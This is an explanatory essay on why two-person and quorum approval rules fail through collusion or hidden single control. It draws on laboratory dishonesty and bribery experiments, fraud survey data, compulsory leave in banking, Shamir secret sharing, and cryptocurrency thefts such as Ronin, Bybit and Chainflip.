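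The scheme came to light after the deputy manager retired in 2017. When the companies asked for new guarantees in January 2018, a different official, who had no stake in the scheme, made the ordinary request that they deposit the full amount in cash. They replied that they had never had to do so before. The official looked for the earlier guarantees and found no record of them.

India's central bank then told banks to connect SWIFT directly to their accounting systems. This is a better remedy than adding a third approver at the same branch, because it creates a record that the people at the branch can't leave out.

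### Partners who lie for each other

Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi studied joint dishonesty in a laboratory experiment published in 2015. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner. The partner then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each participant received that number in euros, so a pair of sixes earned them €6 each. If the numbers differed, neither received anything.

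Honest pairs would report matching die rolls one time in six (16.7%), but the pairs in Weisel and Shalvi's experiment reported a match in 81.5% of rounds. The researchers also tested people who rolled and reported alone, and pairs in which a lie benefited only the other person. Based on the differences they report, people alone reported a match in about 55% of rounds, and pairs in which only the partner gained did so in about 42%.

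The 42% figure is the most relevant to co-signers. People with nothing to gain still often lied to help a partner, and loyalty or generosity seems enough to explain this. Dishonesty was much higher when both partners gained than in either of the other groups.

The partners did not need to discuss anything. Five honest rolls all come up six only about once in 7,776 attempts, so a second player who kept hearing "six" could guess that the first was lying and join in. Similarly, a clerk can signal a willingness to cheat by submitting slightly inflated expenses, and a colleague can signal the same by approving them.

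In 2021 Margarita Leib and colleagues, including Weisel and Shalvi, combined the available experiments on joint dishonesty, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. Groups lied more when the rewards were higher and less when the lie hurt a third party. When the same people interacted repeatedly, they lied more if their partners did, and lying increased as the task went on.

Real signers usually have more to lose than the players in the die experiment, where nobody could punish a lie and lying hurt only the experimenters' budget. Leib and colleagues found less dishonesty in field studies than in laboratory studies. The die players also had no duty to check each other, though the habit of keeping quiet at Malmstrom suggests that a formal duty may not be enough.

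### Are two officials harder to bribe than one?

The German bill of 1975 was based on the assumption that two bank managers would be harder to corrupt than one. If 40% of officials would take a given bribe, and both members of a randomly chosen pair must independently agree to it, only 16% of pairs would take it.

Jan Schikora tested a two-person rule in 2011 with a standard laboratory game in which one player can offer a bribe and another, playing an official, decides whether to accept it and do what the briber wants. Corruption went up in sessions where two people played the official and had to decide together. Schikora also studied the partners' messages and found that arguments about profit tended to prevail over arguments about the harm to others.

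A little algebra shows what such a result requires. Let *p* be the share of people who would take the bribe alone. Both members of a pair are willing with probability *p*², and the pair is split, with one willing and one unwilling, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a split pair ends up taking the bribe with probability *q*. Pairs take it more often than individuals when

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q* > *p*,

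which simplifies to *q* > ½ whatever the value of *p*. A second official therefore makes bribery less common only if the honest member of a split pair wins the argument more than half the time. With *p* at 40%, pairs take the bribe 16% of the time if the honest member always wins, 40% if the two are equally persuasive, and 54% if the corrupt member wins four times in five.

This assumes that working in a pair does not change what each person wants. It may, because a bribe feels less shameful when someone else has agreed to it, and a partner can share the blame. Two officials who must decide without consulting each other come closer to the 16%, because a corrupt one has no chance to persuade the other and takes a risk by trying.

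A laboratory game leaves out some of the rule's real advantages. Outside the laboratory, a briber may have to pay both officials, and each official has to worry that the other will report the offer. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that adding a second official always helps.

### What fraud losses show

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of employees defrauding their employers in 143 countries and territories. ACFE members investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did.

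Collusion probably accounts for part of this gap, since people who work together can get past controls that would stop one person acting alone. But the comparison may exaggerate its effect. Large schemes may need more people. Executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and an executive can more easily recruit subordinates. Investigators also spend longer on large losses, which gives them more time to find accomplices.

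It would be even harder to estimate from these cases how common collusion is. ACFE's members choose which cases to submit, and small thefts that a manager deals with quietly may never reach an investigator, which could make collusion look more common than it is. But collusion could also be undercounted. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. The colleague best placed to report a fraud is often the one who checks the work, and in collusion that person is taking part. Someone who merely looks away, which is tacit collusion, may not be counted as a second perpetrator.

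A successful two-person rule can also make collusion look worse. Without the rule, a company might suffer 100 frauds by individuals and 10 by groups. Suppose the rule stops 80 of the individual frauds and none of the group frauds. The group share then rises from 9% (10 of 110) to 33% (10 of 30) because the rule prevented individual frauds, even though the number of group frauds is unchanged.

### Why honest partners start to cover for each other

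Shared incentives are the most obvious cause, and they need not involve theft. Two employees whose bonus depends on the number of payments their team completes both gain when neither asks questions. The die experiment suggests that paying only one of them this way helps, but the 42% shows that it would not remove the problem.

Loyalty is harder to deal with, since organisations want colleagues to help each other. A crew commander who coaches a deputy before a test is doing the job well, and one who sends the deputy answers during the test probably sees that as helping too. Partners need to know in advance which kinds of help are forbidden, and at Malmstrom this had become unclear.

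Repeated pairing turns one favour into an exchange. Someone who overlooks a missing document today can expect the same tomorrow, but only if the two will work together again. Each favour also gives the partners another secret to protect, so refusing becomes more costly over time. This fits the rise in lying in the repeated experiments, though those lasted minutes rather than years. (Rotation and compulsory leave aim at this cause.)

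A standard that nobody can meet honestly corrupts even people who have no wish to steal and no particular attachment to their partner. Suppose an office requires a full check of every request, which takes 20 minutes, and expects each signer to clear eight requests an hour. Checking eight requests would take 160 minutes, so each signer must miss the target or sign without reading, and each knows that the others do the same. New partners would not help, since they would face the same target. The office could find the problem by timing a full check and comparing it with the quota.

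## Do rotation, random pairing and compulsory leave prevent collusion?

Rotation moves signers to new posts or partners after a set period, which is meant to stop them from building up enough trust to trade favours. With random pairing, a computer picks the co-signer for each request, so a dishonest signer cannot choose an accomplice. Compulsory leave keeps employees away for long enough that somebody else has to do their job and may find anything they have been hiding.

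Leave can work because many frauds need constant attention. Suppose a clerk pockets a customer's $5,000 payment. To keep that customer from complaining, the clerk credits the account with a second customer's payment, and then needs a third customer's money to cover the second. If the clerk is away for two weeks, one of these customers will get a reminder for a bill they have already paid, and the colleague who answers the complaint will have no reason to hide the theft.

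### The arithmetic of a random draw

Suppose 20 people may sign, two of them are corrupt, and a computer draws two signers for every request. An outsider who has bribed the corrupt pair submits a false request, which any honest signer would refuse. In general, if *c* of *n* signers are corrupt, the first one drawn is corrupt with probability *c*/*n*. The second is then corrupt with probability (*c* − 1)/(*n* − 1), so the chance of drawing two corrupt signers is

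*P* = *c*(*c* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If two of 20 signers are corrupt, the chance that random pairing selects both is 2/380, or about 0.5%. An outsider who could choose the signers would succeed on the first attempt.

But the outsider can keep trying. Over 200 attempts, the chance of drawing the corrupt pair at least once is 1 − (1 − 2/380)²⁰⁰, or about 65%. The draw gives good protection only if refusals have consequences. If the organisation investigates one in ten refusals at random, and every investigation ends the scheme, the outsider's chance of success falls to about 5%.

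| People who may sign (two corrupt) | Success at one attempt | Success within 200 attempts, nobody follows up refusals | Success within 200 attempts, one refusal in ten investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 99% | 19% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 65% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.08% | 15% | 0.8% |

The computer must also draw the signers after the request is made. If an office of 20 publishes its pairs every morning, two corrupt signers will be partners about one working day in 19, and they can hold the false request until then. If requesters can see which signers were drawn, they could also withdraw a request before the signers read it and resubmit it until the corrupt pair is drawn. The system should therefore record a withdrawal as a refusal and recognise a resubmitted request even if the amount has changed slightly.

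Random pairing offers less protection in maker-checker, where a corrupt insider can be the initiator and the computer draws only one other person. A clerk with one accomplice among 19 colleagues has a 5% chance of drawing the accomplice on each attempt, ten times the chance of drawing both when two signers are picked at random, and a better than even chance of success within 13 attempts. Random pairing also weakens quickly as corruption spreads. If ten of the 20 signers are corrupt, nearly one in four random pairs will be corrupt.

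### Bribing a stranger

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999), the working paper behind the 2004 article *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. Participants, mostly students, played 30 rounds in pairs, one as a firm and the other as an official, though the instructions used neutral words.

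In each round the firm could send the official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and Abbink tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then made either an honest decision, which gave the firm and the official 36 talers each, or a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the other 16 people in the session. Accepting a bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

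A firm that bribes an official has to trust the official to return the favour. If the firm sends a bribe of 6 talers and the official decides in its favour, both end up with 48 after a 2-taler transfer fee. If the official keeps the bribe but decides honestly, the official ends up with 54 and the firm with 28, less than if it had sent nothing. An official who will meet the same firm again has a reason to give up the extra 6 talers, because another bribe may follow.

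When the same two people played together throughout, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers a round in bribes and officials manipulated 43.3% of decisions. When the computer drew new pairs every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and officials manipulated 14.3% of decisions. Officials in the random pairs were also less likely to manipulate a decision after a firm had offered a bribe, so the fall in manipulation did not come only from firms making fewer offers. Abbink took the figures for fixed pairs from an earlier experiment, which used the same software and almost the same instructions.

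Even with strangers, officials manipulated about one decision in seven. Some people return a favour although they expect nothing more from the other person.

The experiment's conditions favoured rotation more than an office's would. Each firm met only three officials, but the players did not know this and could not recognise each other, whereas two signers who meet again after six months will remember who owes whom a favour. Abbink also separated a briber from an official, while rotating signers separates two people who are supposed to check each other. The result supports rotating signers only if their collusion depends on returning favours, as the bribery did.

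Later experiments broadly agree, but they differ on whom rotation affects. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that, under rotation, officials in both countries were less likely to return a stranger's bribe with a favour. The German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to doing a favour in return for a bribe, so firms had less reason to fear that an official would keep the money and do nothing. Rotation then made no difference to the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and bribery caused fewer harmful decisions. Rotation therefore seems to do more than make bribers distrustful.

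### Auditors whom the factory cannot choose

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor. The rules included a form of rotation, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

This did not prevent false audit reports. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for one air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did.

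Rotation probably failed because the collusion did not depend on a long relationship. A factory could look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor who had to leave one client after three years could use a reputation for leniency to win another. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than the measurements usually cost, and some auditors had probably not taken them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

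Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The changes cut this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

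The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Random assignment is not enough if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. Even with a good fee, repeat measurements are needed because the factory can still pay the auditor on the side. Repeat measurements give only weak incentives if factories choose their auditors, because a lenient auditor will still get more business.

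The repeat visits were probably a strong deterrent. If an auditor falsifies results at ten plants, and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that none is revisited is only 11%. An organisation that draws its co-signers at random could similarly have an outsider re-examine a sample of the requests they approved. This would catch some of the corrupt pairs that the draw produced.

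### Two weeks away from the desk

American bank supervisors have long asked banks to make employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, take leave. The Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) after large trading losses caused by illegal activity. The guidance explains that most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer to be there continually. It therefore recommends that these employees stay away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, and long enough for every pending transaction to clear.

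Most of the detail concerns ways an absent employee could still do the job. The bank must cut off remote access and make sure nobody carries out instructions from the person on leave. Another employee must process the absent person's daily work, which the Federal Reserve treats as the most important requirement. If the work waits for the employee to return, nobody else sees it. Managers must document any exemptions and tell the internal auditors about them. The Federal Reserve kept these requirements when it revised the guidance in October 2025.

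In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had been hiding enormous bets on share prices. The losses came to €4.9 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's inspectors, identifies 947 fictitious trades that made his bets look safe. He cancelled them before anybody had to confirm them and replaced them with new ones, which would have been hard to keep up while he was on leave.

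According to The CFO's *Trade secrets*, human resources asked Kerviel about not taking any holiday, but he deflected the question. Most investment banks require traders to take two consecutive weeks off, which is long enough to reveal positions a trader has built up secretly. A stand-in doing Kerviel's work would probably have wondered why so many trades needed cancelling.

But compulsory leave might not have exposed the fraud if Kerviel's trading assistant had stood in for him. The bank's inspectors found that the assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. They reported signs of collusion, but they could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation and left the question to the courts. Even an assistant who innocently followed instructions could have kept the fictitious trades going while Kerviel was away. A bank should therefore choose the stand-in from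 outside the employee's usual team, and two people who regularly sign together should not cover each other's leave.

### Why the fraud figures do not settle it

In the ACFE's 2026 survey, 27% of the defrauded organisations had job rotation or mandatory leave. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 at organisations without either. They also discovered the fraud sooner, after a median of 8 months rather than 12. When investigators noted that a fraudster had refused to take holidays, the median loss was $250,000 and the fraud typically lasted at least 18 months.

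These figures are consistent with leave and rotation working, but they do not prove it. The survey covers 18 kinds of control, and each was associated with a lower median loss. If each percentage were a separate effect and the effects multiplied, an organisation that adopted all 18 would cut a $200,000 loss to about $36. That is absurd, so the percentages must partly count the same effects. Organisations that require leave probably also have better auditors and more careful managers, who account for some of the reduction attributed to leave. The survey also combines leave with rotation, so it cannot show which matters more.

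Only 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had rotation or mandatory leave, compared with 32% of larger ones. The smaller organisations were also less likely to have each of the other 17 controls.

The survey includes only discovered frauds, and each examiner described the largest case they had recently investigated. An organisation where compulsory leave deterred every fraud would not appear. Leave could also lower the median loss by exposing small thefts that other organisations never notice. Suppose two companies each suffer one fraud of $200,000 and three of $20,000. The company without compulsory leave finds only the large one, so its median loss is $200,000. The company with leave finds all four, so its median is $20,000, although both lost the same amount.

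The figures on holidays come from investigators describing people they already know to be fraudsters, and nobody counts the honest employees who also skip their holidays. Refusing to take leave is therefore weak evidence of guilt, but it is still a reason to insist that the employee take it.

A bank with many branches could get better evidence on compulsory leave by introducing it first at randomly chosen branches and comparing what the stand-ins find there with what ordinary audits find at the others.

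### The price of breaking up a team

Rotation is expensive because people need time to learn a new job. Abbink points out that employers must also pay for more training, and perhaps for better-educated staff, since each official has to know several jobs. The burden is heavier when officials have to move to another town. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes customs services that transfer officials between offices at regular intervals.

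A newcomer may also know too little to object. In January 2007 Kerviel's direct manager resigned, and nobody replaced him until April. Société Générale's inspectors found that the new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and relied on his traders to answer questions. He checked that the desk's overall position stayed within its limit of €125 million, but this could not reveal the fraud because the fictitious trades offset the real ones in the bank's records. The inspectors concluded that he would have caught the fraud if he had regularly consulted the database that listed each day's trades.

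The bank moved this manager for reasons other than preventing collusion, and his predecessor had also missed some fictitious trades. But the case shows that a supervisor with no old loyalties can still be easy to deceive. Before their approval counts, rotated signers need a proper handover and need to learn which records to consult.

Unfamiliar partners may also work together less well at first, as the accidents among newly formed airline crews suggest. This matters most for jobs that two people do together, such as maintaining a missile. It matters less when a co-signer reviews a written request. Unfamiliarity may even help there, because a stranger is less likely to trust the requester about details the request leaves out.

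Rotation can also introduce a corrupt signer to more potential accomplices. Someone who works with 19 partners in turn can sound out each of them, but risks being reported each time. If each partner independently has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that all 19 keep quiet is about 14%.

Random pairing disrupts work less than rotation because everyone keeps the job they know, but it needs a large pool of qualified people. If only three people can judge a request, there are three possible pairs, so any two signers will work together on about a third of requests and have nearly as much chance to exchange favours as a fixed pair. A pool of 20 has 190 possible pairs, so any two signers will work together on about one request in 190.

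Small organisations can rarely find 20 qualified people. The Federal Reserve suggests that smaller banks consider continuous rotation instead of compulsory absence, but rotation among three people soon pairs the same people again. A small organisation may do better to borrow a co-signer from another branch or firm, provided that person can see the original documents and understands the work.

Compulsory leave is less demanding, since it requires a trained stand-in for only two weeks. The stand-in can be less skilled than the absent employee, because customers' complaints and unconfirmed trades tend to reveal frauds that need daily attention. But leave will not expose a fraud that needs no upkeep, such as a single false invoice that two signers approved last year and the company has already paid.

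## When does a quorum of many signers hide a single controller?

Drawing two co-signers at random from a pool of 20 helps only if the pool contains 20 separate people. This is hard to confirm with digital keys, because one person can hold several, and one company can run the computers that store everyone else's keys. Cryptocurrency businesses guard large sums with k-of-n quorums, but in several large thefts the thief had to compromise only one company, laptop or web page, even though the rule required many signatures.

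### Splitting a key among executives

Suppose eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock that each of the other six scientists can open, and eleven people form 462 groups of five. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) used this puzzle to introduce a method that gives each person a single number instead.

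Shamir's scheme lets any three of five people recover a secret number D by giving each person one point on the curve q(x) = D + ax + bx², where a and b are chosen at random. If D is 7, a is 2 and b is 3, the five people get 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92, the values of q at x = 1 to 5. Any three points fix the curve and therefore D. With the first three, D = 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two points are not enough, because for every possible secret there is a curve that passes through both. The scheme does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which keeps every possible secret equally likely, so two people who pool their points learn nothing about D. For a threshold of k people, the curve has k − 1 random coefficients.

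Shamir's business example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key would let any one of them misuse it, while requiring all of them to cooperate would let one absence stop the payments. Instead, each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key. A machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

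Shamir points out that the machine stores no secrets, so the company need not protect it from inspection. But the company does need to prevent tampering, because someone who altered the machine could keep a copy of the key or make it sign a different cheque from the one the executives had agreed to.

In one variant the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one. Signing a cheque takes three shares, so three ordinary executives can sign one, and so can the president alone. With two vice-presidents and six other executives, the company has 13 shares. An outsider who hears that a cheque needs three of 13 shares would probably imagine three people. Shamir presents the unequal allocation as a useful feature, and it is harmless if everyone who relies on the rule knows about it.

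### Approvals that outsiders can see

A multisignature wallet is a program on a blockchain, the public ledger on which a cryptocurrency records payments. It stores a list of keys and pays only when k of them have signed. Each signature appears on the ledger, so anyone can see which keys signed a payment.

With a threshold signature, each signer holds a share of one key. The signers' computers exchange encrypted messages over several rounds and combine the results into a single signature. According to THORChain, a network that uses this method to swap cryptocurrencies, the full key never exists in any one place, which removes the weakness of Shamir's machine, where the key is briefly assembled to sign. But the ledger shows one ordinary signature, so outsiders cannot see who took part or check that more than one person did.

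A multisignature wallet is easier to investigate after a theft because the ledger shows which keys the thief used, though neither method shows who controls the keys.

### Ronin: one company and an old permission

The game company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money through a bridge, which holds coins on one blockchain while equivalent tokens circulate on another. Each withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine computers, known as validators.

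Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran another. In November 2021 Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis, which was struggling with heavy traffic, to sign certain transactions on its behalf. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the arrangement ended in December but that nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 an attacker tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems, took control of its four validators and used the old permission to get the fifth signature.

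Ronin nominally required five of nine signers, but in practice a single company could meet that quorum. The thief took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token designed to be worth a dollar. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts the loss at about $625 million. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea.

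Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) named the small number of validators as the root cause, and Sky Mavis planned to expand to 21 and eventually to more than 100. The number of validators was only part of the problem, because who controlled them also mattered. If nine separate organisations had owned the nine validators, the attacker would have had to get into five of them. A network of 21 validators that needs 11 signatures would be as weak as the old one if a single company ran 11 of the validators.

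Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. Comparing the bridge's balance with the tokens in circulation would have exposed the theft even though the signatures were valid. The third employee at Citigroup caught the $81 trillion credit in a similar way, from the bank's balances.

### Multichain: many servers under one account

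Multichain, another bridge, used threshold signing across a group of servers. Fantom Foundation, a customer, sued it and said the user agreement promised that these servers were "incapable of one-person control". The Singapore High Court recorded this claim in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), but Multichain did not defend the case, and the judge stressed that he was making no finding on its merits.

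Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, on 21 May 2023. His colleagues contacted the server operators and learned that the operators' access keys no longer worked. According to the company's statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in.

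In early July about $130 million left the bridge in what the company called an "abnormal" transfer by an unknown party. A few days later, the company said, Zhaojun's sister moved about $107 million more to protect it, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*. Police then arrested her too. Blockworks' *Multichain* instead interprets the company's statement to mean that the two siblings were responsible for the first withdrawals, so it remains unclear who took that money.

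Whoever was responsible, anyone who could use one cloud account could act as Multichain's whole quorum. A quorum should also keep working after losing a few signers, but Multichain had to shut down after losing one man.

### Bybit: separate people, one web page

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. According to the security firm CertiK, its wallet required several people to approve a transfer on their own signing devices, and the thieves obtained three valid signatures even though separate people held the keys.

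All the signers used the same web page to see what they were signing. It came from an outside supplier, Safe, whose software many firms use to run multisignature wallets. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. According to the security company NCC Group, the altered page worked normally except when Bybit was about to move money out of this wallet. The signers then saw a routine internal transfer, but the request sent to their devices gave the attackers control of the wallet.

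DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that investigators found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems. Checking its own staff, passwords and computers would therefore not have revealed the problem. The three approvers at Citibank had also shared a screen, but they misread it, whereas Bybit's signers correctly read a screen that showed false information. A fourth signer would have seen the same transfer on the same page. A device that showed the actual request in plain words would have helped more, because that request did not match what the page showed.

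### Chainflip: a flaw that 150 validators shared

Humanity Protocol's loss of $36 million in June 2026 resembled Ronin's. Its wallets required three signatures out of six or three out of five, but one developer's computer held backups of seven of the keys, made by accident during an earlier launch. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* describes how malware on that computer gave the attacker control.

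The theft from Chainflip, an exchange that moves money between blockchains, is more instructive because nothing published suggests that one owner controlled its signers. Up to 150 validators held shares of its signing keys and replaced the keys every three days. Each payment needed 100 validators to sign. On 21 November 2026 an attacker took bitcoin, ether and dollar tokens worth about $12.6 million. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the payments carried valid signatures, which the attacker produced outside the network with stolen key shares.

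The attacker registered as a validator with the minimum deposit and never joined the active group, but registration alone allowed connections to the active validators' computers. Chainflip suspects that a flaw in a third-party networking component let the attacker run code on those computers and read the shares, according to Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor*. Chainflip has not confirmed every step.

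If this is right, the number of validators mattered far less than it appeared to. If an attacker had an even chance of stealing each share, independently of the others, the chance of collecting at least 100 of 150 would be only about 3 in 100,000. But if every validator runs the same faulty component, an attacker who can exploit it on one computer can probably exploit it on most.

Narula (2026) makes a similar argument about a theft from Liquid, a network run by a federation of members. A software bug caused the theft, so adding thousands of members would not have helped.

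Because Chainflip used threshold signatures, the forged approval looked normal from outside. But Chainflip numbers its withdrawals in order, and The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that the data firm Bitquery noticed a 39-digit number on the attacker's withdrawal from the Ethereum vault, when the count had reached only about 315,000. Its signature was the only one of 299,677 since 2023 to break the sequence.

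The bitcoin left about half an hour before the ether, according to The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026). The first theft produced a warning but no automatic response. If the warning had paused all payments at once, the attacker might not have reached the Ethereum vault, which lost about $4.86 million.

| Case | What the rule required | What was enough | Amount taken or moved |
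|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | One company's systems | About $625 million |
| Multichain, 2023 | Several key servers | One executive's cloud account | About $237 million in two transfers |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 signatures | One supplier's web page | About $1.46 billion |
| Humanity Protocol, 2026 | 3 of 6 and 3 of 5 keys | One laptop | $36 million |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 validators | One flaw in shared software (suspected) | About $12.6 million |

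### Finding the smallest set that suffices

An organisation can check for this weakness before an attack by listing every person, firm, cloud account, device supplier and display that could affect an approval. It then records the approvals that each one could produce without the signer, as Sky Mavis could for Axie DAO, or obtain by misleading the signer, as Safe's altered page did. Finally, it looks for the smallest group on the list that could together produce or obtain k approvals.

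In symbols, let A(c) be the set of approvals that party c controls in either way. The audit looks for the smallest number m of parties for which

|A(c₁) ∪ A(c₂) ∪ … ∪ A(cₘ)| ≥ k.

When two parties control some of the same signers, each shared approval counts only once toward their combined total. If one firm controls signers 1 to 4 and a cloud company hosts signers 3 to 5, together they control five approvals, not seven.

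Suppose that under a five-of-nine rule like Ronin's, Firm A runs validators 1 to 4 and five other organisations run one each. The organisation that runs validator 5 has let Firm A sign for it. Firm A therefore controls five approvals and can complete a payment alone, so m is 1.

The same list shows who can block payments. Blocking takes n − k + 1 signers, which is five under a five-of-nine rule. Firm A has permission to sign for validator 5, but that organisation can still sign for itself, so Firm A can withhold only its own four approvals. The table compares some possible repairs.

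| Rule | Fewest organisations that can complete a payment | Fewest that can block every payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9, permission in force | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 9, permission revoked | 2 | 2 |
| 8 of 9, permission in force | 4 | 1 |
| 8 of 9, permission revoked | 5 | 1 |
| 5 of 9, nine separate organisations | 5 | 5 |

Revoking the permission creates no new problems, but Firm A still needs only one partner to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold to eight, as Ronin did after the theft, makes stealing much harder, but any two validators can then stop all payments by failing, and Firm A can stop them by itself. This drawback mattered to Ronin, which had originally chosen five because some validators lagged behind the network. Spreading the validators over nine organisations protects best against both dangers but takes longest to arrange.

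The audit must then cover suppliers as well as owners. If the nine organisations all read requests on one supplier's web page, that supplier can control what all nine approve, and m falls from 5 back to 1. The same happens if five of them keep their keys with one cloud company or buy their signing devices from one dishonest dealer. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that thieves took $86 million to $93 million from users of more than 300 devices, apparently sold by one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of the devices found an added chip and antenna that transmitted the recovery phrases, which let anyone recreate the keys.

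Saved approvals can also let one person control a quorum. In April 2026 an attacker took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform, after misleading two of the five people on its security council into signing transactions in advance. Approvals on that blockchain normally expire quickly, but BlockSec (2026) explains that these signatures used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely. Whoever holds such a signature controls that approval, even if the signer has since become suspicious.

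An audit this broad will nearly always find something that all the signers share, because most computers depend on a few common pieces of software. A result of 1 is therefore not automatically a reason to abandon the quorum. Corrupting a widely used operating system is much harder than infecting a developer's laptop, and more people watch for it. The auditor should record how difficult each route is and who would notice an attack on it. These are judgements, so two competent auditors may rank the same routes differently.

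The list also goes out of date. An audit of Ronin in October 2021 would have found that Sky Mavis needed a partner to reach a quorum, and an audit about a month later would have found that it didn't. OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits blockchain software, says that reviewing the code alone doesn't settle who controls what, how many parties can approve or veto critical operations, or whether anyone revisits the answers.

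### What public records can measure

Anyone can count the keys on a multisignature wallet and read its threshold, but the count gives only the largest possible number of controllers. Counting keys across thousands of wallets therefore can't establish how concentrated control is. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline*, which accompanies a tool for inspecting these wallets, acknowledges that the tool can't detect when several keys are on the same device. For Humanity Protocol, the tool would have found three-of-six and three-of-five rules that appeared sound.

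Public records can prove some concentration of control, such as when the same key appears on several wallets, but not that signers are independent. With threshold signatures, outsiders cannot even count the signers from the ledger. Investigators find the real number of controllers after a theft, but only for quorums that have failed, so their findings don't show how common hidden control is. Auditors could produce a better estimate by picking wallets at random and getting private access to the contracts, cloud accounts and devices behind them.

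### When concentration is a deliberate choice

People who run young networks can defend limiting control to a small group. They may have few outside operators to choose from, and one team can fix an urgent fault faster than nine organisations can agree on it. Sky Mavis made part of this argument after the Ronin theft, saying it had accepted trade-offs "while racing for mainstream adoption". A single controller can also be a legitimate design, as with Shamir's president, who can sign alone.

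The defence works only if the people whose money is at risk know about the choice. Someone who hears "five of nine" will assume a thief needs five separate victims. Alongside the nominal quorum, an operator should publish the smallest number of independent parties that can complete a payment, what those parties can do alone, how much money they could move and when the arrangement will end. If Fantom is right about the user agreement, Multichain could not have used this defence, because the agreement promised the opposite.

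One objection is that such a notice tells thieves whom to attack. The operator can publish the number and the roles but show the names, machines and locations only to an independent auditor. Thieves willing to spend weeks on an attack will often work out the structure anyway, so secrecy probably protects the operator's reputation more than the customers' money.

A planned end date also does not limit losses before it arrives. THORChain kept using an older signing scheme while a contractor built its replacement, which was due in the first half of 2026. In May, a single validator in a network of more than 100 took about $10.7 million. Peterson (2026) describes the older cryptography as broken.

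Until the replacement is ready, a cap on the amount at risk gives firmer protection. KelpDAO had no such cap in April 2026, when a thief took $292 million that depended on a single verifier, according to the software-checking company Runtime Verification. If that verifier could have released only $5 million a day, stealing that much would have taken almost two months.

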